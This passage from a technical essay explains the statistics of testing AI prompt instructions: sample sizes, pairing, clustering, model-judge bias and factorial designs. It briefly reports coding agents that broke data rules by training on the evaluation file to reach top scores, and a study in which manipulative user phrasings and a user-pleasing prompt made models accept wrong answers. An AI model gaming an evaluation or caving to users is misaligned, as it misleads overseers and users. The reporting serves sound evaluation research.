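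*w*² drops out if the operator cares only about those particular *m* tasks, such as a fixed set of reports that an agent writes every night, because the tasks are then not a sample from a larger set. Usually, though, test tasks represent future requests.

Repeats can also be very useful if *w*² is small. Wang compared two models on SWE-bench Verified as they trained from the same starting point, and the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth as large as that from random outputs. Two prompts that differ by one line, given to the same model, may well produce behavior as similar as that of Wang's two models. An operator can check this with a pilot that collects at least two outputs per task from each version. The variance of the observed differences across tasks includes 2*s*²/*r* as well as *w*², so the operator has to subtract 2*s*²/*r* to estimate *w*². When Wang skipped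 the equivalent correction on a mathematics test with five answers per question, the estimate was off by about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce the error.

When an operator tests several wordings of an instruction to learn about the underlying request, the variance between wordings adds a term to the formula. This term shrinks only when the operator tests more wordings, not more tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested four prompt wordings on a multiple-choice exam and found that average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. This 1.4-point spread is small, but many instructions also have small effects.

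### How many outputs

In the simplest design, each version of the prompt gets its own random tasks and produces one output for each, so that all the outputs are independent. The number of outputs needed for each version, or arm, of the experiment is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

Here *p* is the pass rate, *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail score, and *δ* is the effect to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. For a 4-point change from a 70% pass rate, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.0016, or about 2,060 outputs per arm. (Using the exact variance in both arms gives about 2,130 for a fall to 66% and 1,970 for a rise to 74%.)

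The number of outputs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting a 10-point change takes about 330 outputs per arm, and detecting a 2-point change takes about 8,240. An operator who wants to detect a 4-point effect from removing each line of a seven-line prompt needs eight versions (the full prompt and seven with one line removed) and almost 16,500 outputs in total.

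Running both versions on the same tasks lowers this number. With separate tasks, one version may get more of the hard ones by luck. Comparing the two versions on each task cancels out its difficulty. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is typically close to *p*(1 − *p*), half of what it would be with separate tasks. This would cut the 2,060 to about 1,030.

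Wang's explanation is that about half of the variance of a single score comes from task difficulty and the other half from random outputs. At a 70% pass rate, *s*² is then about 0.105. Suppose also that the instruction's true effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, which makes *w*² 0.01. Detecting an average effect of 4 points would then take:

| Outputs per task and version | Tasks | Outputs per version |
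|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| 2 | 565 | 1,130 |
| 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
| 10 | 153 | 1,530 |
| 50 | 70 | 3,500 |

With fewer than about 50 tasks, no number of repeats is enough. If tasks are plentiful, one output per task and version is the most efficient choice. But writing a good task and a reliable way to score it can cost far more than running it. If a new task costs *c* times as much as one output, the number of repeats that minimizes the total cost is roughly the square root of *c* × *s*²/*w*². With these figures and *c* = 10, that is about ten repeats.

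To get the benefit of pairing, the operator also has to analyze the data in pairs, by computing one difference per task and then the standard error of those *m* differences.

### Measured variation between identical runs

These calculations use convenient numbers, and real agents can vary a lot. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated one long task many times. A coding agent received a working program that predicts whether an airline flight will leave late, and had up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers then scored the program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so guessing would score 0.5. The whole study covered 584 runs. In the main part, the researchers ran each of the six pairings of three agent programs and two models 52 times, with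 the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine.

The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. When two agents on the same model were compared by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

The researchers estimated how many runs a comparison needs using the approximation 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)². This is the sample-size formula above, with 2 × 7.85 rounded up to 16. Telling apart the best and worst agents on one model would have taken 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model. These numbers may be too low for planning, because the researchers picked the largest gaps after seeing the data.

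A few unusual runs can also have a large effect on the results. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Including them raises the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133. An operator should therefore decide before the experiment how to treat runs that break the rules or crash.

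With a single task (*m* = 1), 52 repeats give a precise result for that task but no estimate of *w*². When the researchers rescored the same programs on flights from the following year, the gap between the best and worst pairings shrank from 0.0095 to 0.0021, so a difference that is well measured on one task may be much smaller on a slightly different one.

Bjarnason and colleagues used the opposite design, with many tasks and few repeats. The standard deviation of the overall pass rate was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. They calculate that, with the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 full runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These calculations treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they also leave out *w*².

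The results of both studies could also reflect any changes at the provider during the experiment. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the names of the models and the versions of the agents, but a company that hosts a model can change the underlying build or the routing of requests at any time. They tested a larger model a day after the smaller one, so its advantage of 0.0091 could partly reflect such a change. They think this unlikely because an earlier comparison on a single day found a similar gain. An operator can largely avoid the problem by running both versions of the prompt on each task at about the same time, in random order.

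### Clustered observations

When an agent writes 20 functions in one session, the 20 checks of whether it followed an instruction not to write comments are correlated, because an agent that comments its first function will probably comment the others too. If each session gives *k* observations and the correlation between observations in the same session is *ρ*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the observations were independent. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect.

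With 20 functions per session and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 1,000 functions from 50 sessions are about as informative as 95 independent functions. The simplest safe analysis is to compute one score per session, such as the share of functions without comments, and treat each session as one observation.

Tasks can be clustered as well. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used a set of school mathematics problems in which each template comes in many variants. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which don't account for this clustering, contained the right score only 51% of the time.

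The penalty for clustering depends on how alike the clustered tasks are. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from 12 code repositories, and tasks from the same repository are only weakly correlated. Forty tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. When two prompts are compared on the same tasks, the relevant correlation is between the tasks' differences in score. This may be lower than the correlation between the scores themselves, because pairing already removes shared difficulty.

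The usual statistical corrections estimate the correlation within clusters from the data, so they work badly with few clusters. One common method, which resamples whole clusters, produced intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and never with a single repository. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other data, such as earlier evaluations, and widened the intervals accordingly, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. Spreading the tasks over many sources from the start is still better.

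### Floors, ceilings and small samples

The variance of a pass-or-fail score is largest at a pass rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, so scores near either end are easier to measure precisely. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested software that stops an evaluation early once the estimates are precise enough, and found that very high and very low scores needed fewer trials than middling ones.

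An instruction cannot raise a score that is already at the maximum or lower one at the minimum. Suppose that an agent without a certain instruction always passes 60 of 100 tasks, always fails 20, and sometimes passes the other 20. If the instruction adds 20 points on those last 20 tasks and does nothing elsewhere, its average effect is only 4 points. If the experiment used only the tasks that the agent sometimes passes, the average effect would be 20 points, and about 100 outputs per arm would be enough to detect it even without pairing. Zhang and colleagues chose their tasks this way.

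This kind of selection can backfire in a deletion test. The agent may always pass a task because of the instruction, so an operator who runs only the deployed prompt and drops every task with a perfect score would drop the tasks where deleting the instruction does the most damage. The operator should select tasks using results from the prompt with and without the instruction, then collect new outputs for the test itself, since tasks chosen for extreme results tend to have less extreme results when rerun.

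The formulas above also work poorly for extreme scores, because they assume that averages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is a good approximation only in large samples. If an agent asks before deleting a file in 20 of 20 trials, the usual standard error is zero and the 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%, so the agent could still be deleting files without asking one time in seven.

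In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object for this reason to the normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). In their simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval for a single score. For paired or clustered comparisons, they recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and update it with the data. Pilditch adds that the usual methods assume equal variances, an assumption that evaluation data often violate.

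The normal approximation can be inaccurate for a paired comparison even with 100 tasks, because only tasks whose results differ between the two prompt versions help show which is better. Suppose 12 tasks pass only with the instruction and 6 pass only without it. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.16, while an exact calculation that treats these 18 tasks as fair coin flips gives 0.24.

Small tests should use exact or Bayesian methods, which require nothing extra, but the importance of these methods shouldn't be overstated. Miller recommended the normal approximation only for large numbers of questions, and coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is a small error compared with the 51% coverage Qiu found when related problems were treated as independent. An operator with several hundred tasks should address clustering first.

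### Errors by model judges

A program can count the words in an answer or run a coding project's tests. For questions that require judgment, such as whether a refusal was appropriate, experimenters often ask another language model to grade the outputs. The grades then also contain the grading model's errors.

Messing measured how much judges affect the result of a safety test, using three model judges and 141 responses from four models. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result. Another 16.7% came from disagreements between judges about particular responses, and 12.4% from differences in how judges reacted to changes in the prompt. Adding responses does not reduce the variance from leniency, so an experiment with a single judge can give a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. Using three judges and three prompt wordings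 cut the standard error by 49%, but cost nine times as much.

Judge error is less of a problem when comparing two versions of a prompt. If the same judge grades both and is too lenient by the same amount, the leniency cancels in the difference. Two other problems remain.

A judge's random errors make effects look smaller. Suppose a judge approves 90% of the good outputs and 20% of the bad ones. The share it approves is then 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true share of good outputs, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 7. An operator who knows the two error rates can correct for this by dividing the observed difference by 0.7. This also divides the standard error by 0.7, so the experiment needs about twice as many outputs to compensate.

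The more serious problem is a judge whose errors depend on the instruction. Suppose that 80% of outputs are good with and without a limit on answer length, but the judge tends to reject short answers and approves only 80% of the good ones when the limit is in place. The approval rate would fall from 76% to 68%, even though quality hadn't changed, and collecting more outputs would only make the 8-point drop look more certain. Averaging several judges will not help if they share the same bias. It is sensible to hide from the judge which version produced an answer, but the answer's length would still reveal the version.

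To correct for the judge's bias, people can label a random sample of outputs from each version without knowing which version produced them. For each version, the operator averages the judge's grades over all the outputs, averages the human label minus the judge's grade over the labeled outputs, and adds the two averages. This removes the judge's bias, even if the bias differs between versions, as long as people make no systematic errors.

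The number of human labels then limits the precision. Suppose each version has 2,000 judged outputs, people label 200 of them, and the judge is wrong in 15% of cases, about equally often in each direction. The corrected pass rate for one version has a standard error of about 2.9 points, hardly better than the 3.2 points from using the 200 human labels alone. If the judge were wrong in only 3% of cases, the standard error would be about 1.6 points.

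## Full factorial experiments, main effects and interactions

A full factorial experiment runs every combination of the instructions under test. Two instructions give four prompt versions, three give eight, and *k* instructions give 2ᵏ. The seven-line prompt therefore has 128 versions, from the empty prompt to the deployed one. The four pass rates for the testing instruction (A) and the word limit (B) already make up a full factorial of two instructions:

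| Prompt version | *x*₁ (A) | *x*₂ (B) | *x*₁*x*₂ | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −1 | +1 | 67% |
| A only | +1 | −1 | −1 | 79% |
| B only | −1 | +1 | −1 | 65% |
| Both | +1 | +1 | +1 | 69% |

The last column of signs is the product of the first two. It is +1 when A and B are both present or both absent, and −1 when only one of them is present.

### The regression model

The standard model for two instructions is

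Response = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂ + random error

Because the columns are balanced against each other, each coefficient can be worked out without the others. One adds up the four pass rates with the signs in the relevant column and divides by four:

- *b*₀ = (67 + 79 + 65 + 69) / 4 = 70
- *b*₁ = (−67 + 79 − 65 + 69) / 4 = 4
- *b*₂ = (−67 − 79 + 65 + 69) / 4 = −3
- *b*₁₂ = (67 − 79 − 65 + 69) / 4 = −2

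Adding an instruction changes its *x* from −1 to +1, a change of two units, so an effect is twice its coefficient. The main effect of A is +8 points and that of B is −6, as before. The interaction is −4 points, half the difference between A's effect with B present (4 points) and with B absent (12 points). B's effects, −10 points with A present and −2 with A absent, give the same interaction.

An instruction's removal effect is its main effect plus the interaction, which gives 8 + (−4) = +4 for A and −6 + (−4) = −10 for B. Subtracting the interaction instead gives the effect of adding each instruction to an empty prompt, +12 for A and −2 for B. With seven instructions, the removal effect of A is the sum of 64 terms: its main effect, six two-way interactions, 15 three-way interactions (how much a two-way interaction depends on a third instruction), and so on up to one seven-way interaction.

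Many regression programs use 0 for absent and 1 for present, which changes what the coefficients mean. The same four pass rates then give 67 + 12*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 8*x*₁*x*₂. The coefficient of A is now its effect in an empty prompt, and the interaction is the whole difference of −8 instead of half of it. If 1 stands for "deleted", the coefficients of A and B become the removal effects with their signs reversed. All of these versions are valid, but a published "effect of A" could be 4, 8 or 12 depending on the coding, so comparing two studies requires knowing which coding each one used.

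Negative interactions like this one also turn up in real documents. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) placed the same rule in a software specification as a closing paragraph, as a table row, in both places, or in neither. Models complied 19% of the time with no rule, 23% with the paragraph, 42% with the row and 34% with both. The paragraph raised compliance by 4 points on its own but lowered it by 8 when the row was already there, an interaction of −6. The study concludes that the weaker statement competes with the stronger one. That may be right, but the experiment used only 31 test units with three repeats each, so part of the 8-point drop could easily be chance.

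### Seven main effects from one set of outputs

Detecting a 4-point effect at a pass rate of about 70% takes 2,060 outputs on each side of the comparison. If an operator collects about 4,100 outputs in a full factorial, roughly 32 from each of the 128 versions, half come from prompts with A and half from prompts without it, which provides about the required number on each side. The same outputs can be split by whether B is present to test B, and likewise for each of the other five instructions.

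Deleting one line at a time takes almost 16,500 outputs. It needs more than the factorial because outputs from the prompt without A can't be used to measure B. The operator could reduce the total to about 13,700 at best by collecting more outputs from the deployed prompt, which is used in every comparison, and fewer from each deletion. In general, a factorial testing *k* lines needs 2/(*k* + 1) as many outputs as deleting one line at a time with equal numbers of outputs per prompt. The reduction grows with the length of the prompt, although a long prompt needs a design that uses only some of the combinations.

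When plenty of tasks are available, it is better to run each task under a few versions chosen at random, for example 1,030 tasks with four versions each, than to run the same 32 tasks under all 128 versions. An instruction's effect varies from task to task, so a small set of tasks limits how precisely the average effect can be estimated.

### What the saving leaves out

The factorial reaches this precision for main effects, while the deletion experiment measures removal effects. These are the same only if there are no interactions. The table shows what 4,120 independent outputs can achieve for each:

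| Quantity estimated | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Main effect of A, from the factorial | 1.4 points |
| Interaction of A and B, from the factorial | 1.4 points |
| Removal effect of A, from deleting one line at a time | 2.9 points |
| Removal effect of A, from the factorial, allowing for two-way interactions | 3.8 points |
| Removal effect of A, from the factorial, allowing for all interactions | 11.4 points |

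An interaction is as easy to measure as a main effect of the same size, because both compare half of the outputs with the other half. But interactions are often smaller, and an effect half as large takes four times as many outputs to detect. This experiment would detect a 4-point interaction 80% of the time and a 2-point interaction about 29% of the time.

The last row is so imprecise because the operator has assumed nothing about how the instructions combine. Only the 32 outputs from the deployed prompt and the 32 from the prompt without A then help estimate the removal effect, and the other 4,000 or so go unused. Even if the operator assumes that there are no interactions among three or more instructions, the factorial is worse for learning removal effects than deleting one line at a time. It is better only if the operator can also safely ignore most of the two-way interactions.

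### The dispute over dropping interactions

Economists who run field trials have argued about this assumption. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined 27 factorial experiments that five leading journals published between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen of them used the short model, which has no interaction terms. More than half of the results lost statistical significance under the long model, which includes the interactions.

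This criticism of the short model is partly a disagreement about what to estimate. In a balanced factorial, the short model correctly estimates the main effect, which is 8 points for A, whether or not there are interactions. The long model, with absent coded as 0, gives 12 points because it estimates the effect of A when B is absent. Muralidharan and colleagues want effects measured against "business as usual", which in a field trial means that people receive none of the other treatments. A policymaker who plans to introduce one program usually needs that estimate. The long model also has a larger standard error (by a factor of about 1.4 with two treatments), so a result can lose significance even if the estimated effect is no smaller.

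For a prompt, business as usual is the deployed prompt with every instruction present. The short model is therefore wrong for deciding whether to delete an instruction, for much the same reason as in a field trial, but the error is in the opposite direction. The right answer for A is 4, not 12.

Muralidharan and colleagues recommend leaving the interaction cells empty when interactions are not the main interest. In a trial of two programs, this means that nobody receives both. In a prompt experiment where each deletion is a treatment, it means never deleting two lines at once, which is the one-at-a-time experiment. This is a reasonable argument for that design, which wastes outputs only if the goal is to estimate main effects.

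Testing each interaction and dropping those that are not significant can discard real ones. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that most factorial experiments are too small to detect interactions, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that an interaction is absent. The estimates that do reach significance tend to be larger than the true interactions. With a standard error of 1.4 points, an estimate has to exceed 2.8 points to be significant, so if the true interaction is 2 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 40% too large.

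Choosing the model from the data also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because they don't account for the choice. *Forward selection and post-selection inference in factorial designs* (Shi, 2024) presents a more careful procedure, developed jointly with Ding and Wang, that adds interactions by a fixed rule. It also gives a way to draw inferences afterwards, including when the rule selects the wrong terms. This helps with the confidence intervals but doesn't reduce the number of outputs needed to detect a small interaction.

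### How large interactions are in practice

Whether an operator can ignore interactions depends on how large they are, and few experiments on prompts have measured them well. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) made an unusually clean measurement in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They gave two freely available models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, 8,192 different prompts that all ended in the sum "3+2=". Each prompt contained one of seven short instructions or none, and any subset of ten worked examples, five correct and five wrong. The response variable was the probability of "5" as the next token, divided by its probability after the bare sum. They read this probability directly from the model instead of estimating it from sampled outputs, so it had no sampling error.

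Main effects alone explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Because there was no sampling error, the rest must come from interactions. Adding interactions among up to four worked examples raised the explained share to 78–86%, depending on the model and the fitting method. Many of the important pairs included a wrong example, and two wrong examples together usually did less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

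The main-effects model predicts poorly for the kind of prompt that matters for deletion. The response for the bare sum is 1 by definition, but the model predicts 1.6 for Mistral-7B and 3.3 for GPT-OSS-20B. A model without interactions fits best for prompts that contain about half of the components, because most combinations are of that kind. Its errors can build up towards the extremes, which are the empty prompt and the deployed prompt.

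The task was a single sum, so these percentages are weak evidence about real system prompts. The seven instructions never appeared together, so the experiment can't show how they interact. Mistral-7B's score rose by 0.18 with the instruction to add the two numbers when doing addition and by 0.13 with the instruction to subtract them, which suggests that the content of these instructions had little effect.

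*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested three factors with three levels each: output format (free-form, JSON or XML), persona (none, a generic developer or an expert), and urgency (none, moderate, or extreme, with a production outage and the threat of losing one's job). Five OpenAI models each answered 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations, for a total of 22,140 answers. For GPT-4o-mini, prompts with all three kinds of instruction scored on average 7.6 points lower than the sum of the separate effects predicted, and the worst combination scored 12.2 points lower. The researchers call this shortfall a three-way interaction and describe it as "super-additive degradation".

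Their formula takes the score of the combined prompt and subtracts the baseline and the three separate effects:

*I* = actual score − (baseline + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

In the full model, the remainder after this subtraction, *I*, is the sum of the three two-way interactions (format with persona, format with urgency, and persona with urgency) and the true three-way interaction. A large *I* therefore does not show that all three instructions are needed to cause the problem. The published averages for GPT-4o-mini are enough to separate the four terms. The interaction of format with urgency averages about −10 points, the two interactions involving persona about +1 each, and the three-way interaction roughly zero.

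Averaged over the personas, the pass rates for GPT-4o-mini work out as follows:

| | No urgency | Moderate or extreme urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form code | 72% | 81% |
| JSON or XML | 79% | 79% |

Adding either a required format or an appeal to urgency raises the score by 7 to 9 points, and adding both is no better than adding one, as you would expect if the two instructions were redundant. "Degradation" seems a misleading word for this, since six of the eight triple combinations still score higher than the bare prompt. An operator whose prompt requires JSON could probably delete the line about urgency without lowering the score, but would keep it if they had tested it only in an otherwise empty prompt.

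The interaction also depended on the model. GPT-4o fell short of the additive prediction by an average of 4.2 points, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini exceeded it by 1.3 and 1.7 points. All of these models are old, and the results for the two later ones give some hope that such interactions are weaker in current models.

A main effect near zero can hide two large effects in opposite directions. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the system prompt together with four kinds of manipulative phrasing in the user's message. The system prompt prioritized either accuracy or pleasing the user. The manipulative phrasings were demands for obedience, insults, promises of approval, and "reality denial", which told the model to accept the user's description of reality as correct. The researchers tested all 32 combinations on six models,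 using multiple-choice questions from a pool of about 30,000. They measured how often each model answered correctly and how often it accepted a wrong answer that the user suggested.

Every model was less accurate with the system prompt that put pleasing the user first than with the other system prompt. The researchers coded the two prompts as −1 and +1 and fitted their regression to the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. GPT-5's coefficient for the system prompt was −1.96, so switching to the user-pleasing prompt lowers the log-odds by 3.92, which divides the odds of a correct answer by about 50. For Qwen3-Max, the least affected model, the switch divides the odds by about 1.6. Because every condition used one of these two prompts, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from one prompt lowering accuracy and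 how much from the other raising it.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, reality denial had almost no main effect on giving in (a coefficient of 0.10, not significant), but its interaction with the system prompt was −0.54. Reality denial multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 under the prompt that put accuracy first, and by about 0.4 under the other prompt. Qwen3-Max shows a similar reversal. An operator who looked only at main effects would have concluded that this phrasing had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and would have missed the model's vulnerability under the accuracy-first prompt, which is the one a careful operator would choose.

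An and colleagues included the interactions between the system prompt and each phrasing but left out the interactions between phrasings, which they could have estimated from their data. That part of their analysis therefore also used a short model.

Their use of log-odds adds a complication because two instructions can interact on one scale and not on another. An instruction that always doubles the odds of success raises a pass rate of 50% to 67% and one of 90% to 95%. If a second instruction raises the starting rate from 50% to 90%, the two have no interaction in log-odds but an interaction of −6 in percentage points. Log-odds are often better for describing how a model behaves near a floor or ceiling. But the results should be converted back to percentage points before deciding whether to delete an instruction, because that decision depends on how many tasks fail.

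A factorial can also include factors other than instructions, such as the model. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) studied whether models can tell, from a summary of an agent's memory, that the memory holds something the agent must no longer use, such as a plan the user has cancelled. The agent may still use old information in some cases, because a question about how something has changed requires both the old value and the new one. One test measured how often a model judged a question about the current value to be riskier than one about the change, so guessing would score 0.5. When the instructions asked only whether outdated content was present, four of the five models scored between 0.35 and 0.44. When the instructions stated the rule about questions of change, two of those four, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored at least 0.88, but the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and Haiku 4.5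 reached only 0.48 and 0.55. Testing the new wording on a small model to save money would have missed most of its effect on the larger ones.

### Crowding

Some interactions come from the number of instructions and not from any particular pair. Crowding is the tendency of each added instruction to lower compliance with the others. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested it by asking five models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, all of which a program could check. The design crossed six numbers of rules with four text formats and two positions, the system prompt or the user's message, with 20 essays per combination for each model. These are the shares of essays that followed every rule:

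| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

A fall in this measure does not by itself show crowding. If a model follows each rule 99% of the time regardless of the others, it will follow all of 10 rules in 90% of essays and all of 160 in 20%. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o's compliance with an individual rule fell from 94% with one rule to 85% with ten, while the share of answers that followed every rule fell from 94% to 21%. If the model followed each of ten rules 85% of the time independently, it would follow all ten in 20% of answers, so the fall to 21%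 comes almost entirely from compounding the smaller decline in compliance with each rule.

The fall in Eliav's experiment is too steep for that explanation alone. If Claude Sonnet 5 had complied with each rule as often as it did with ten rules, about 60% of its essays with 80 rules would have been perfect, but none of the 160 attempts were. Better evidence comes from five rules that were present throughout, such as a required first word and an exact number of paragraphs. The share of essays that followed all five still fell to about zero by 80 rules. The wording of these five rules had not changed, so the added rules must have caused the fall.

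Adding rules to the essay prompt could have reduced compliance with the word limit in two ways. The model might lose track of a long list of rules, or the essay might become harder to write. Most of the added rules required or banned particular words, and an essay that has to include dozens of required words has less room to meet a word limit. Kutomanov objects that nearly all studies of this kind fail to separate these two explanations, and gives the example of a rule limiting the length of lines of code. Two models followed that rule in 97% and 99% of cases when it was given alone, and in 2% and 20% when five other style rules were present. These figures don't show how much of the drop is due to the models' limits and how much to a harder task.

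Kutomanov tested rules that cannot interfere with each other, each telling the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of replacements right, and about half as many when every word needed replacing. Adding rules can therefore lower accuracy even when the rules do not compete, at least in a small model from 2024.

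Newer models are much better at following simple rules. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tests models with up to 500 instructions to include particular words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeats the test and finds that leading models now start to drop instructions at about 2,000, up from 200–300 within a year. Eliav advises redesigning a prompt once it reaches roughly 40 instructions, which is about the length of the median instruction file in Chakrabarti's survey. That seems too strict for most prompts, because all of Eliav's rules applied to every essay, whereas a line about deleting files or adding libraries is irrelevant to most tasks.

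The rest of the context can weaken an instruction's effect even if it contains no competing rules. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) measured how revisions to instruction files for coding agents change compliance with the revised rules. The revisions raised compliance by 0.37 to 0.42 in a short, single-answer setting, but by only 0.07 to 0.28 in a realistic agent context of 15,000 to 40,000 tokens, with a system prompt, tool descriptions and earlier exchanges. An operator who tests instructions in a stripped-down prompt to save tokens is therefore likely to overestimate their effect in the product. Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 0.27 to 0.33 in general but, as expected, by only 0.12 when the rule duplicated another, though this last figure rests on 27 cases.

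Crowding is a problem for factorial experiments because it consists of many small interactions with the same sign. Suppose that one line in a 39-line prompt raises compliance with its request by 60 points when it is alone, and that each of the other 38 lines reduces this effect by one point. Each interaction is then only −0.5 points, far too small to detect in an experiment of ordinary size. The main effect, averaged over prompts containing about half of the other lines, is 41 points, but the removal effect, measured with all the other lines present, is 22. A main-effects analysis would reveal no problem with the model and would overstate the effect of deleting the line by almost a factor of two.

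Because of the same small interactions, deleting a line may slightly raise compliance with each of the other 38. An experiment that scores each line only on its own request will miss this benefit. The operator can detect it by also measuring average compliance with all the remaining instructions.

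## Fractional factorial designs and aliasing

A fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of the combinations in a full factorial. For the seven-line prompt, eight of the 128 versions are enough to estimate all seven main effects, as long as the instructions don't interact. If they do interact, each estimate is a sum of a main effect and some interactions. Statisticians call this aliasing.

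### Eight versions for seven instructions

The construction starts with all eight combinations of A (run the tests), B (the 100-word limit) and C. In a full factorial of three instructions, the products of their columns of signs (AB, AC, BC and ABC) would serve to estimate the interactions. The fraction uses these four products to decide which versions contain the other four instructions:

- D = AB
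- E = AC
- F = BC
- G = ABC

These rules are the design's generators. D = AB means that a version contains D if A and B are both present or both absent, and otherwise leaves D out. In the invented example C to G have no effect on the pass rate, so the pass rates follow from A and B alone:

| Version | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 67% |
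| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 79% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 65% |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 69% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 67% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 79% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 65% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 69% |

Each instruction's estimated effect is the mean of the four versions with it minus the mean of the four without it. For A this gives 74 − 66 = +8 points and for B 67 − 73 = −6, both correct. The estimates for C, E, F and G are zero, which is also correct. But the versions with D average 68% and those without it 72%, so D appears to have an effect of −4 points even though its true effect is zero.

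The 4 points come from the interaction of A and B, whose column of signs is identical to D's. Collecting more outputs would make the estimate of −4 more precise but would not fix this. An operator who trusted the estimate would delete D, which might be there for a reason that the pass rate doesn't capture, such as protecting files. If D instead added 4 points, its estimate would be zero, and the operator might delete a useful line.

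### Deriving the alias pattern

Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, written I. Multiplying both sides of D = AB by D therefore gives I = ABD, and the other generators give I = ACE, I = BCF and I = ABCG. Statisticians call these strings of letters "words". Multiplying two words and cancelling the letters that occur twice gives another word, so ABD times ABCG is CDG. Similarly, ABD, ACE and BCF multiplied together give DEF. The four original words and all their products make 15 words in total.

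To find what shares a column with D, multiply each word by D. ABD becomes AB, CDG becomes CG and DEF becomes EF, while the other 12 words give interactions among three or more instructions. If those are negligible, the estimate for D is really D + AB + CG + EF. The same steps give the rest of the pattern, which Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, also derives:

| Estimate for | Value | What it adds up |
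|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | A + BD + CE + FG |
| B | −6 | B + AD + CF + EG |
| C | 0 | C + AE + BF + DG |
| D | −4 | D + AB + CG + EF |
| E | 0 | E + AC + BG + DF |
| F | 0 | F + BC + AG + DE |
| G | 0 | G + CD + BE + AF |

All 21 pairs of instructions appear somewhere in the table, so every two-way interaction distorts exactly one main effect.

### Adding the reversed versions

A foldover is a second batch of versions with every sign reversed. Instructions that were present are now absent, and the other way round:

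| Version | Instructions present | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A, B, C, G | 69% |
| 10 | B, C, D, E | 65% |
| 11 | A, C, D, F | 79% |
| 12 | C, E, F, G | 67% |
| 13 | A, B, E, F | 69% |
| 14 | B, D, F, G | 65% |
| 15 | A, D, E, G | 79% |
| 16 | None | 67% |

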